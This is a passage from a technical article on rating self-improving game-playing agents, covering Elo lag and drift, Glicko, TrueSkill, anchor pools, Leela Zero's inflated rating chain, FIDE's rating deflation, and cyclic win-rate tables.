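The first term is the error in the starting ratings, which fades as games accumulate. Δ/κ is the cost of changing skills, and 2η²/κ is the noise from luck. κ is the guaranteed rate at which Elo corrects its errors:

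$$\kappa = \tfrac{1}{8}\,\eta\,e^{-4M}\lambda,$$

where λ measures how well the games connect the pool. Δ is an upper limit on how much the skills are expected to change between games. It limits the sum of the squared changes plus 4M times the sum of their absolute sizes.

Because κ is proportional to η, a larger step size η reduces the drift term and increases the noise term. The two terms balance when η is proportional to √Δ, the step size Zanetti suggests. This confirms the general rule that K should be larger when skill changes faster.

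For an agent that steadily gains a small amount g per game, the absolute change dominates Δ, so Δ is roughly proportional to g. The theorem's step is then roughly proportional to g<sup>1/2</sup>, whereas the direct calculation in the earlier example gave g<sup>2/3</sup>. If the agent learned a hundred times more slowly, K would fall by a factor of 10 under the theorem and about 22 under the direct calculation.

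The difference comes from a cautious step in the proof. When a skill changes, the effect on the squared error depends on how wrong the rating already was. Zanetti's proof uses the largest error that the limits ±M allow, although the actual lag is usually much smaller. A footnote in the paper gives another bound that depends only on the squared change but divides it by κ² instead of κ. With that bound, the drift term is proportional to g²/η², like the squared lag in the example, and the best step is again proportional to g<sup>2/3</sup>. The exponent 2/3 is the better guide for a steadily improving agent.

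The theorem's bound is also too loose to provide error bars for an ordinary league. With ten players whose skills are within 400 points of the average, all pairs equally likely to meet, and K = 32, κ is about 0.0000005, and the noise term alone is hundreds of times larger than the largest squared error those limits allow. The bound is still true, and it is useful because it shows how the error depends on the step size and the speed of change.

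### When the rated games are also the training games

Zanetti assumes that the result of a game does not affect either player's later skill. This is reasonable for an agent that trains elsewhere and plays rated games only as a test, but false for an agent that learns from its rated games, as agents in self-play often do.

According to Zanetti, this independence is assumed for simplicity and could potentially be relaxed. The paper gives the example of matchmaking based on current ratings, which the proof could handle as long as small rating changes don't greatly affect who plays whom. The paper doesn't work out the case where a result changes a player's skill.

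The bound on the expected error may still hold in that case, because its proof covers the worst possible relation between the rating error and the next change in skill. Zanetti also proves that large errors are unlikely, but this stronger guarantee relies on independence. It also requires that differences between the paths the skills could take fade over time, which isn't true if a lucky discovery early in training makes an agent permanently stronger.

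The noise in a rating could depend on whether an agent learns from its losses or its wins. Suppose an agent gains two points of skill after every loss and none after a win, so it still gains one point per game on average. At K = 32, a win raises its rating by 16 points relative to its skill, and a loss lowers it by 18. Luck now moves the error by 17 points per game instead of 16, and the noise rises from 53 points to 57. If the agent learned only from wins, the noise would fall to 50.

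These effects are small because this agent learns very little from one game. When an AI instead rewrites its whole strategy after a defeat, its rating falls just as its skill may be rising sharply, and no average rate of change describes that well.

### Letting uncertainty grow with time

Glicko's rating deviation measures uncertainty, as TrueSkill's σ does, but the two systems increase it at different times. TrueSkill adds the same amount before each game, whether the last game was a minute or a year ago. Glicko adds a constant to the variance for every rating period, a length of time the organiser chooses. Suppose the organiser sets this constant so that an established player's deviation would rise from 50 points to a newcomer's 350 after 100 periods without play. After ten such periods, the deviation would be 120.

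Glicko's approach suits agents that train between rated games. TrueSkill uses the same τ whether an agent has had a million training updates since its last game or none. An organiser who knows the training schedule could measure time in training updates instead of days, so that the uncertainty grows only when the agent could have changed.

*The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) adds a volatility for each player, which rises when results are erratic or a consistent player suddenly does much better. Glicko-2 can therefore respond to a jump in skill that the organiser didn't know about, but only after enough surprising results.

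### Expecting improvement

Glicko and TrueSkill model drift by assuming that a player's skill is as likely to rise as to fall before each game. *TrueSkill 2* also takes the player's experience as an input, so it can account for the fact that people tend to improve with practice.

Suppose we expect the agent from the first example to gain 0.8 points per game, so we add 0.8 points to its rating before each game. The update then has to cover only the remaining 0.2 points per game. The best K falls from 22 to about 8, and the total error falls from 54 points to about 32. But if the agent stops improving and we keep adding 0.8 points, its rating will settle about 70 points too high. We could estimate the expected gain from earlier runs of the same training method, but they may not show when this run will plateau.

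TrueSkill 2 predicted 68 per cent of past Halo 5 results correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the original. Besides allowing for experience, the new version uses kills, squad membership, skill in other game modes and each player's tendency to quit. The comparison covers all these additions together, so it doesn't show how much the allowance for experience contributed.

### Revising old ratings from later games

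If an agent wins 80 per cent of its games in May against opponents it was level with in April, those games are also evidence of its skill in late April. Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill don't use this evidence, since they never revise past ratings. Whole-History Rating (Coulom, 2008) uses it by fitting the ratings of all players at all times together. It models the results with Bradley–Terry and links each player's successive ratings by a random drift. As in Glicko, the variance of the change in rating between two dates is proportional to the time between them.

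Estimating skill on a given day from later games as well as earlier ones largely removes the lag from the middle of a training curve. When an agent improves steadily, earlier games pull the estimate down, later games pull it up, and the two effects cancel. If skill really drifts at random, using both sets of games also halves the variance. For a settled player at TrueSkill's default drift, σ would fall from 38 Elo points to about 27.

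The latest rating gains much less, since there are no later games to correct it. But Coulom found that Whole-History Rating predicted results better than Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill. One likely reason is that it also revises the ratings of past opponents, as any batch fit does. It takes more computation than the other systems, but in 2008 it could already add a new game in less than a thousandth of a second.

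TrueSkill Through Time applies the same idea to TrueSkill. Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2007) introduced it in *TrueSkill Through Time: Revisiting the History of Chess* and used it to compare chess players who lived decades apart. They gave each player a separate skill for every year, linked to the skills for the years before and after.

Both methods blur sudden changes. If an agent improves by 200 points in one update, the fitted curve rises gradually, so the last version before the update may look about 100 points too strong and the first version after it about 100 points too weak. A smoothed curve is therefore a poor guide to which training update caused an improvement.

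### Using the quality of moves

A chess game produces one result but dozens of moves, so a rating system that used the moves might detect a change in skill sooner. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026) propose such a system, DD-Elo, in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*. A chess engine measures how much each move worsens the player's position compared with the best move available. DD-Elo compares this loss with the loss expected from a player of that rating and adds up the evidence as the game goes on. When the total reaches a threshold in either direction, the system records a fixed bonus or penalty. The displayed rating is the ordinary Elo rating plus the sum of these corrections. Older corrections count for less and less, which also limits how far the displayed rating can differ from the Elo rating.

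Zhou and colleagues tested DD-Elo on games from the chess site Lichess, using players with at least 100 rated games and leaving out the fastest formats. In periods when a player's Elo rating rose or fell steadily, 74 per cent of the corrections, measured by size, went in the direction of the trend. But the correction pointed the right way only 53.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

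On average, DD-Elo reached each new rating level only 0.28 games earlier than Elo, whose lag is about 22 games at K = 32. That gain would make no practical difference to someone rating a learning agent, although Zhou and colleagues describe DD-Elo as significantly faster.

The test also had no independent measure of skill. Its "true" trend was the player's own Elo rating, smoothed over games before and after each point. If a player's moves showed an improvement that never appeared in the results, the test would count the correction as a mistake. Simulated players with known skills, or a series of frozen versions with accurate ratings, would make a better test.

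The method needs a reliable way to evaluate moves. Zhou and colleagues suggest it could work for Go and shogi, which have strong engines, and for poker, where other algorithms can evaluate decisions. It would be less useful for a new game without a strong engine, or for an agent that plays better than the program evaluating it.

### When to enter a new version as a new player

Random drift is a reasonable model for a person whose form goes up and down. Over n games, it produces a typical change of τ√n, because the rises and falls partly cancel. With TrueSkill's default τ, that is about 40 Elo points in 100 games and 160 in 1,600. An agent that gains one point per game gains 100 and 1,600 points over the same periods, so the model fits worse the longer the agent improves. The model also doesn't estimate the trend, so even after 1,600 games of steady progress, its expected change before the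 next game is zero.

A sudden jump in skill fits the model even worse. If a training update makes an agent 200 points stronger, its skill changes by 50τ at once, which is practically impossible under the model. TrueSkill therefore attributes most of the agent's first unexpected wins to luck. Zanetti's guarantee for the rating at a particular moment also requires a limit on how much skills can change in one step. The guarantee for ratings averaged over many games allows occasional jumps, as long as the expected change per step stays small.

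When we know an update has happened, we can enter the new version as a new player. It starts without the old version's results, and the old version can stay in the pool as a frozen opponent. For an update that adds 200 points, we can compare entering a new player with keeping the old TrueSkill entry at the default drift. As before, the opponents have known strengths close to the agent's rating.

| Games since the update | Old entry: average lag | New entry: standard error |
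|---|---|---|
| 25 | 154 | 70 |
| 100 | 68 | 35 |

The new entry is clearly better here. For an update that adds only 20 points, the old entry is better, because its record is almost correct and a new entry would need hundreds of games to match its precision. The two are about equally accurate for a change of roughly 70 to 85 points, depending on how many games the new version will play. With a larger τ the old entry catches up faster, so the change has to be bigger before a new entry is worthwhile.

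When earlier updates show how large a change to expect, a useful middle course is to keep the old μ and raise σ once, at the moment of the update. If changes are typically about 100 points, we would add 100² to the variance. After 25 games, the standard error would be about 59 points, compared with 70 for a new entry. If updates usually help, we could also raise μ by their average gain.

An agent that learns after every game has no separate versions, but we can save a copy at regular intervals. If we can run those copies on demand, we don't need a tracking system to measure progress. Each copy can play as many games as we need to rate it precisely, and a batch fit gives ratings with no lag. We still need a tracking system on a live ladder, where a program has to choose the next opponent immediately, or where the organisers can't save the agents that other people enter. In those cases, it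 helps to ask developers to announce each update, since we can use even a rough date to decide when to raise σ.

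## Keeping the scale fixed while the players improve

The lag calculations above assumed that the opponents' ratings were correct and constant. When the opponents are learning too, ratings in a closed pool don't show progress that all the players share, while ratings from a chain of matches, where each new version plays only the one before it, tend to exaggerate progress.

### Shared progress cancels out

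Suppose four equally strong agents are all rated 1500. Then A gains 300 points of true skill, B gains 200, C gains 100 and D gains nothing. If each pair plays one game with K = 32, the average changes are +24.0 for A, +8.3 for B, −8.3 for C and −24.0 for D. After many more games, the ratings settle around these values:

| Agent | True gain | Settled rating | Rating if D stays at 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
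| A | 300 | 1650 | 1800 |
| B | 200 | 1550 | 1700 |
| C | 100 | 1450 | 1600 |
| D | 0 | 1350 | 1500 |

C has improved by 100 points but lost 50 points of rating, because the average improvement was 150. If all four had improved by 300 points, no rating would have changed. The gaps between agents are right in both rating columns, but only the last column shows how much each agent improved. The system produces that column by updating A, B and C after their games against D but never changing D's rating, which lets new points enter the pool through D.

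Düring, Torregrossa and Wolfram (2018), in *Boltzmann and Fokker-Planck Equations Modelling the Elo Rating System with Learning Effects*, describe the same effect in a large population that learns by playing. Leaving out random fluctuations and the effect of confidence, a game between players i and j changes i's rating R and true strength ρ like this:

$$R_i' = R_i + \gamma\,\bigl[S_{ij} - b(R_i - R_j)\bigr], \qquad \rho_i' = \rho_i + \gamma\alpha\,\bigl[1 + b(\rho_j - \rho_i)\bigr].$$

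S is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that gives the expected result, γ sets the speed of both changes, and α sets how much players learn. The last bracket is 1 for a player who meets an equal, nearly 2 for one who meets a much stronger opponent and nearly 0 for one who meets a much weaker one. The two players' brackets add up to 2, so every game adds 2γα to the total strength but leaves the total rating unchanged.

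If everyone plays everyone equally often, mean strength therefore grows at the constant rate γα while the mean rating stays where it started. By the paper's own calculation, its remark that ratings will rise along with strength can't be true of the average rating. *Steady states of an Elo-type rating model for players of varying strength* later subtracts the shared growth and proves that the remaining pattern of strengths and ratings can be stable. Without random fluctuations, the weaker players would eventually catch up, and everyone would then have the same constant rating while improving forever.

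In real leagues, ratings also shift when agents join or leave. Suppose a newcomer starts at 1500 in a league of 20 equal agents rated 1500, but is 300 points stronger than they are. Once the ratings settle, the newcomer is at 1786 and the others are at 1486, although nobody's skill has changed. A weak agent that enters at 1500 and leaves at 1200 raises the others' ratings, because they keep the 300 points it lost.

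### Underrated juniors in chess

The World Chess Federation (FIDE) has had the newcomer problem on a large scale. Sonas (2024) analysed five years of rated games for the federation and reported the results in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*. Players with a 200-point advantage should have scored 76 per cent but scored only 68 per cent, which corresponds to a real gap of about 130 points. Players rated near 1000 scored 19 per cent against opponents rated near 1400, although the formula predicted 8 per cent. Between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in strength were only about 60 per cent of the rating differences.

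Sonas mainly blames the formula for a player's first rating. From 2010 to 2013, nearly half of all first ratings were between 1600 and 1899. Players who started very low tended to gain points and those who started very high tended to lose them, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. From 2015, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and these newcomers were underrated from the start. They took points from established players, who then became slightly underrated and took points from their own opponents.

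He also points out that the number of players rated 2200 or more had stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 since 2010, while the whole list grew enormously. That could just mean that few of the newcomers became masters, so the mismatch between ratings and results is better evidence.

FIDE's K-factors correct part of the problem. Under the regulations FIDE (2023) approved, players keep a K of 40 until the end of the year they turn 18, if they are rated below 2300. Most established adults have a K of 20. Suppose a junior rated 1500 plays at 1700 strength and meets an adult whose rating of 1500 is correct. On average the junior gains 10.4 points per game and the adult loses 5.2, so each game adds 5.2 points to the pool. When two juniors meet, one loses what the other gains, even if both are improving.

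On 1 March 2024, according to FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024), all players rated between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase. The formula was

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + 0.4\,(2000 - R),$$

which moved a player from 1000 to 1400 and another from 1500 to 1700. It affected about 350,000 people, or 85 per cent of rated players, according to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*. FIDE also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400, because in Sonas's simulations the deflation quickly returned if the lower range stayed open.

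The new formula for first ratings adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Suppose a newcomer scores one point in five games against opponents rated 1500. Those games alone would give a first rating of 1260. With the imaginary draws, the average opponent is rated 1586 and the score is two out of seven, which gives 1428.

When Sonas recalculated the ratings for 2022 and 2023 as if the one-time increase had happened at the start of 2022, the favourites' shortfall fell by about two-thirds. He expected games between juniors to remain the biggest weakness, since juniors mostly play one another. Chess Scotland has a rule for this case, under which two equally rated juniors who draw both gain points, but FIDE preferred to keep its calculation simple. *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, a post by the chess blogger vladchess (2025), reports that ratings above 2000 have continued to deflate. It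 relies on the distribution of ratings, which can't show by itself whether the players were as strong as before.

FIDE had to infer the drift from millions of games because no chess player's skill stays the same for 15 years, but the organiser of an AI league can save a program and bring it back unchanged.

### The unchanged network that gained 882 points

Leela Zero was an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes how volunteers' computers produced its training games from October 2017 to February 2021. Each newly trained network played a match against the current best one and replaced it only if it won convincingly, a rule called gating. The project set random play at zero and gave each promoted network its predecessor's rating plus the Elo difference from their match. By the summer of 2018 the ratings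 were near 12,000.

The project also ran test matches against a fixed network from ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go program. It calculated ELF's rating by adding ELF's lead in the match to the rating of its Leela Zero opponent. On a consistent scale, ELF's rating would have stayed about the same. These are the match results from 2018 posted in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a forum thread that chut started, leaving out one with an uncertain opponent:

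| Date | Leela Zero version | Its rating | ELF's score | ELF's rating | ELF's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | about 130 | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 | 468 |
| 5 May | 136 | 10,959 | 94% | 11,444 | 485 |
| 20 May | 141 | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 | 375 |
| 29 July | 157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 | 168 |
| 30 July | 159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 | 236 |
| 16 August | 166 | 12,065 | 74.0% | 12,247 | 182 |
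| 25 August | 172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 | 146 |

ELF's rating rose by 882 points from 4 May to 30 July, although the network stayed the same. A gap that large would mean that the July ELF would beat the May ELF in 99.4 per cent of games. Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,114 points over the same period. A forum member called Uberdude subtracted ELF's rise from Leela Zero's and concluded that Leela Zero had improved by only 232 points, and that its scale was therefore inflated by a factor of about five.

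The scale was certainly inflated. If Leela Zero had really gained 1,114 points, it would have gone from 468 points behind ELF to 646 points ahead, but it was still losing about four games in five. The factor of five is less certain, because it depends on which two matches we compare:

| Period | Rise on Leela Zero's scale | Gain measured against ELF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May to 29 July | 1,076 | 300 | 3.6 |
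| 4 May to 30 July | 1,114 | 232 | 4.8 |
| 5 May to 30 July | 885 | 249 | 3.6 |
| 4 May to 25 August | 1,506 | 322 | 4.7 |

Luck in the matches adds more uncertainty. If each match had 400 games, the 95 per cent interval for the 232-point gain runs from about 150 to 310, so the ratio could be from 3.6 to about 7, with five as a reasonable central estimate.

The results of 29 and 30 July also show that the inflation wasn't steady. Version 157 was the last of a series of smaller networks, and version 159 was one of the first larger ones. The project's scale put version 159 ahead by 38 points, but against ELF it did 68 points worse.

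All these figures measure progress against a single opponent. Another member of the forum, Bill Spight, suggested that successive versions of Leela Zero shared weaknesses, which ELF could exploit but which didn't show up in their matches with one another. If so, Leela Zero might have improved more against other opponents than against ELF. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) notes that Leela Zero also trained on games played by ELF networks. ELF therefore wasn't an independent test, because that training may have taught Leela Zero to play better against ELF in particular.

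### How promotion turns luck into rating points

Gating can inflate ratings even when the new networks are no better. Suppose a new network is exactly as strong as the current one and must win 55 per cent of 400 games to replace it. It wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it has about a one in 39 chance of winning 220 or more. A score of exactly 55 per cent adds 35 points to the rating. Some networks that pass score higher, so the average gain among those that pass is about 40 points.

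A network that falls short by bad luck never enters the chain, so nothing offsets these gains. The highest of AAArena's 16 evaluations tends to be too high for the same reason, but in the chain each promotion adds its error to the earlier ones.

This effect is large enough to explain most of what happened to Leela Zero. Between the matches of 4 May and 30 July, the project promoted about 29 networks, which gained an average of 38 points each on the project's scale but 8 points each against ELF. If every candidate were really 8 points stronger than the current network, about one in 15 would pass the 55 per cent threshold, and those that passed would appear to gain about 42 points on average, five times their real improvement.

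The calculation is approximate because the project didn't apply the threshold to every network. Version 158, the first of the larger networks, entered at a rating of 11,775, below its predecessor's. From version 159 to version 172 the average gain was 30 points, so some of those networks must also have been accepted with scores below 55 per cent.

Rating each promoted network on new games would have removed this bias, as it would for a best-of-16 score. Chance errors would still add up along the chain. With 400 games between evenly matched versions at each link, each link has a standard error of about 17 points, so after 100 links the rating difference between the first and last versions has a standard error of about 170 points.

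A chain can give wrong ratings even without gating. Leela Chess Zero, a related project for chess, was accepting every new network, good or bad. In May 2018 its official ratings put network 253 at 241 points above network 223, and network 303 at 311 points above it. A tester, Albert Silver, had the three play one another directly. He reported in the forum thread *LCZero* (2018) that, over hundreds of games, network 253 came out 8 points below network 223 and network 303 came out 57 points below it.

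If each official match had an error of 17 points, a chain of 80 would typically be off by about 150, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a discrepancy of 368. Forum members mentioned several critical bugs in the program during that period. The official matches also used some randomness in the opening moves, which may have favoured different networks than Silver's games did. Each network may also have learned to beat its predecessor without getting better against older ones, which the next section discusses.

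The Leela Chess Zero project warns that self-play tends to exaggerate gains compared with games against other engines. Matches between distant versions of the same program can also expose this problem, as Silver's test did without using any other engines.

### How to build a set of anchors

An anchor is a frozen player whose rating the system never changes. AAArena uses its pool of human-written programs as anchors, and Game Arena gets a similar effect by keeping the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant. One anchor is enough to set the level of the scale, but it doesn't make every other rating reliable. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixed one baseline agent's rating at 1000 and found that the ratings of unchanged agents could vary significantly depending on which other agents took part.

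An anchor is least useful when it is far weaker or stronger than the agents being measured. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tried to place a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, on a rating list for professional Go players. One estimate relied on Pachi, an older program 1,868 points weaker, which should beat AlphaZero in about one game in 47,000. Variants of the calculation gave AlphaZero ratings of 3813, 3419 and 3174, and the paper warns that the exact value is unreliable because the gap is so large.

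Long distances therefore need a ladder of intermediate anchors. For a fixed total number of games, we can work out the best distance between neighbouring anchors. If they are too close, the ladder has many links and each link adds an error. If they are too far apart, the stronger one wins nearly every game and each result reveals little. The standard error of the whole distance is lowest when the spacing d makes

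$$d^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

as large as possible, where p is the stronger anchor's chance of winning. Under the Elo formula, the best spacing is about 420 points, where the stronger anchor wins 92 per cent of the games. A spacing of 200 points needs about 1.8 times as many games for the same precision, but it relies less on the exact shape of the formula at large gaps. Something between 200 and 300 is probably a good compromise.

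Live Elo ratings also need enough games against the anchors, because games between two learners can't measure progress that both have made. Suppose all the learners gain one point of skill per game and K is 32. If every opponent is an anchor of similar strength, the learners' ratings trail their true skill by about 22 points. This shared lag grows to about 89 points if only one game in four is against an anchor, and to about 255 if only one in ten is. The learners may still be ranked correctly among themselves, but they would be badly underrated relative to any frozen version.

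Matches between distant versions and between separate training runs keep the rest of the scale consistent. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, used both for a program that plays Go on a small 9 × 9 board. They were aware that Leela Zero's method was thought to inflate ratings. Their two training runs produced about 1,000 networks, which they connected through roughly 13,000 pairings of at least 30 games each:

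- Every network played the versions 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations away in its own run.
- One network in four also played 16 members of a slowly changing panel.
- One network in three also played the network of the same generation in the other run.

They then fitted all the ratings together. The matches between more distant generations stop small errors from building up along a single chain, and the matches between the runs put both on one scale. The ratings of the second run's final networks still looked inflated. Morandin and colleagues suggest this was because these networks had mostly played weaker ones. Adding stronger opponents from outside the run, or waiting until later generations existed, might have corrected the inflation.

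Anyone who has the saved networks can repair a rating scale afterwards by rating them together. To compare Go programs, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* rated roughly every fifth Leela Zero network from version 30 to version 225 in a common pool with ELF and a newer program, KataGo.

In a few games, perfect play can serve as an absolute standard. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained agents to play Nim, in which players take counters from heaps and a simple calculation gives the best move. In the version with seven heaps, the agent's Elo rating against its own predecessors generally rose until it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training, but its neural network found the best move hardly more often than random guessing. The agent also searches ahead before it moves, so it may still have become better at beating its earlier versions. The rating alone did not show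 how far the agent was from playing well.

### OpenAI Five's 83 reference agents

The best-documented early use of anchors during training comes from OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the 83 frozen reference agents used to rate it, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. The researchers calculated these agents' TrueSkill ratings from many games the agents played against each other, and set the rating of an agent that moved at random to 0. On this scale, a simple scripted agent that could beat beginners was at about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions was at 254.

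During training, a separate group of computers repeatedly downloaded the newest version and tested it like this:

1. Start the new version at the previous version's final μ.
2. Play it against reference agents within 10 points of its rating.
3. After each game, update the new version's rating but leave the reference agent's rating unchanged.
4. After 750 games, record the rating and download the version that is now the newest.

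The researchers set the drift τ to zero because each version stayed the same during testing. They produced a new rating about every two hours.

The range from 0 to 254 TrueSkill points equals about 12,200 Elo points, as long as Leela Zero's scale. Leela Zero's scale was a single chain, but the reference agents were only about 3 TrueSkill points apart on average, so each could play many others close to its own strength. Opponent selection also kept the games informative. The paper equates a 10-point gap with a win rate of 85 per cent. That roughly fits the TrueSkill formula for a new version with the full starting σ, but between two agents of known skill the favourite should win more than 95 per cent of games.

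With 750 games, the standard error of a version's rating is about 0.3 TrueSkill points. Four smaller training runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, so variation between runs mattered much more than luck in the test games.

The researchers kept adding reference agents during the project because OpenAI Five became too strong for the old ones, but they used one fixed set for all the results in the paper. The game itself still changed. With each change to Dota 2, the researchers adapted the old agents' code so that those agents could still play, but only the newer agents had trained on the current version. The paper acknowledges that this inflated the newer agents' ratings.

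Most of the reference agents also came from the same training history as the agents they tested, and OpenAI Five played 20 per cent of its training games against its own past versions. A high rating could therefore partly reflect practice against similar opponents. Matches against professional teams provided a small outside check. OpenAI Five lost both its games at a major tournament in August 2018 and won its two games against the world champions.

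### Linking two training methods in ShuttleArena

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) uses a fixed pool to compare two ways of choosing training opponents in simulated badminton. Each of five runs trained for 3 million steps, mostly against recent versions of itself. Training then continued in two branches, one with the same kind of opponents and one with a wider range of older versions.

To rate the agent, Ding froze copies of it and played them against a fixed pool of 30 earlier and later versions, one from every 200,000 steps of training. Each pair played 200 rallies. Because the two branches share opponents from the pool, a Bradley–Terry fit to the results rates them on a common scale. The branch with recent opponents levelled off at around 3 million steps, while the branch with more varied opponents kept improving until 5 or 6 million.

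With 200 rallies, the 95 per cent interval for a single win rate near one half is about ±7 percentage points. A rating based on all 30 opponents uses 6,000 rallies and has a standard error of only about 5 Elo points. Ding therefore shows the variation between the five runs, which is the larger source of uncertainty. He also publishes the full table of win rates for one run. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but some remained vulnerable to an older style, a weakness that cannot be seen from the rating curve alone.

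The comparison may favour the branch with varied opponents, because 70 per cent of that branch's training opponents were older versions, and the fixed pool also consists mostly of older versions. The agents may have improved in general, or they may only have become better at beating the kind of player used to rate them. Testing both branches against a few opponents from a separate training run, which neither branch had played, could show which explanation is right.

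### When anchors stop working

As agents improve, they eventually beat an anchor almost every time. After 100 games against the anchor, the standard error of an agent's rating is about 40 points if it wins 75 per cent of them, and about 175 points if it wins 99 per cent. A single lucky win for the anchor can then change the agent's rating by more than a month of training does.

It helps to add a stronger anchor before this happens, while the old ones still win some games. The organiser freezes a recent version, plays it against several existing anchors and fixes its rating. Any error in that rating carries over to every agent rated against the new anchor and to every later anchor. The standard error is about 9 points with 1,600 even games and about 27 after ten such replacements in a row. Choosing the new anchor because it has just set a record rating would bring back the bias of Leela Zero's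 promotions, so its permanent rating should come from new games.

An anchor can also change without anyone noticing. Leela Zero's ratings applied to networks that considered up to 3,200 positions per move, and the same network would play worse with less search. The organiser therefore has to preserve the software, the search settings and the rules of the game along with the network. If the game changes, as Dota 2 did, the anchors need to play one another again under the new rules. Even then, agents that trained on the new version keep an advantage.

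The hardest problem to detect is an agent learning to exploit the anchors without improving against other opponents. Suppose an agent wins half its games against each of five equally strong anchors, then discovers a trick that beats one of them every time but works against no other opponent. Its overall score rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and its rating by 70 points. With 25 anchors, the same trick would add only 14 points. Using more anchors therefore makes such a trick inflate the rating less, but not if the anchors all come from the same training run and share the weakness.

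The best protection is to keep some anchors, and the records of their games, out of both training and the games used to choose between versions. These hidden anchors should come from other training runs or use different methods, such as hand-written programs. The organiser can then give each agent one rating from the anchors it has trained against and another from the hidden ones. If the first rises by 200 points and the second by 50, most of the apparent progress doesn't carry over to new opponents. Once anyone uses results against the hidden anchors to adjust the training, the organiser needs new ones.

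## Testing whether one number fits the results

An agent that beats familiar anchors but loses to hidden ones needs at least two numbers to describe it. A rating system averages the two kinds of result into one number, which hides the difference between them. The table of results usually shows this difference, as long as enough different pairs have played each other.

### A learner that goes round in circles

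Suppose a version of rock, paper, scissors involves some luck, so that the right choice wins only 76 per cent of games. A learner trains against its own latest version. It starts with rock, learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, so its first six versions go through the cycle twice.

Each version beats the one before it 76 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 200 Elo points. Matches between neighbouring versions therefore give ratings of 0, 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1000. The fourth version is rated 600 points above the first, which implies that it would win 97 per cent of games between them, but it would win only half because both play rock.

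When every version plays every other, each beats two opponents 76 per cent of the time, loses to two others just as often, and wins half its games against its double, so it wins exactly half of its games overall. A batch fit of all the ratings matches each player's total wins, so all six ratings come out equal.

The equal ratings fairly reflect the learner's lack of progress. But they also predict an even game for every pair, and 12 of the 15 pairs are far from even. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that many different tables of win rates lead to identical Elo ratings.

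Cycling may partly explain why Leela Chess Zero's official chain of ratings put one network 311 points above an older one that beat it in direct games. Replaying the matches between neighbouring networks would have helped to find the cause. If the small gains had appeared again in new games, the likely cause would be cycling; otherwise, it would be luck or bugs.

### Checking every pair

The test is to compare the predicted win rate with the observed one for every pair that has played. For a pair with n games, a predicted win rate p and an observed win rate o, the difference in standard errors is

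$$z = \frac{o - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}} .$$

With 100 games and an even prediction, one standard error is 5 percentage points, so paper's 76 per cent against rock is 5.2 standard errors too high. In a table of 45 pairs, about two will be more than two standard errors out by luck alone. To judge the table as a whole, we measure each pair's error in standard errors, square it, and add up the squares. If the model is right, the sum should be close to the number of pairs minus the number of independent rating differences. Six versions have 15 pairs and 5 independent differences, so the sum should be about 10, and it would exceed 18.3 by luck only one time in 20. The circling learner's sum would be more than 300.

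The size of the gaps between predicted and actual win rates matters as well as the test result. With many thousands of games per pair, the ratings will fail the test over a gap of even one percentage point, which would hardly change a ranking. With only 20 games per pair, they can pass despite a serious cycle, where A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Gaps can also come from how the games were run, for example if one player always moved first or someone updated a "frozen" version halfway through.

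Checking three players at a time shows where a single rating fails to fit the results. Each win rate is converted into an Elo gap, and the gaps are added around the loop from A to B, B to C and C back to A. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if every such loop adds up to zero. For rock, paper and scissors the loop adds up to 600, the same 600 points that the second rock gained in the chain.

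### Splitting results into ratings and cycles

The same paper splits any full table into a transitive part, which ratings can express, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Let A<sub>ij</sub> be the Elo gap implied by the win rate of i against j. Then

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij},$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is player i's average gap over all n players, counting a gap of zero against itself, and C<sub>ij</sub> is whatever is left over.

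Suppose A beats B 85 per cent of the time (300 points), B beats C 76 per cent (200 points) and C beats A 64 per cent (100 points). Averaging gives ratings of +67 for A and −33 for both B and C. Subtracting the rating differences leaves exactly 200 points for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. The results therefore combine a somewhat higher average strength for A with a rock, paper, scissors cycle of 200 points. A likelihood fit gives slightly different ratings (49, −21 and −28) because it matches total wins, while this method averages log-odds. The two methods agree when the point differences around every loop add up to zero.

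Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, keeps some of the cyclic part. In its simplest form each player has a rating r and a point (x, y) on a plane, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j)}},$$

with ratings in units of 173.7 Elo points. The extra term is zero when two points lie in the same direction from the centre and changes sign when the players swap places. If we give rock, scissors and paper equal ratings and space them evenly round a circle of radius 1.15, each beats the next one round 76 per cent of the time. More complicated cycles need more pairs of coordinates.

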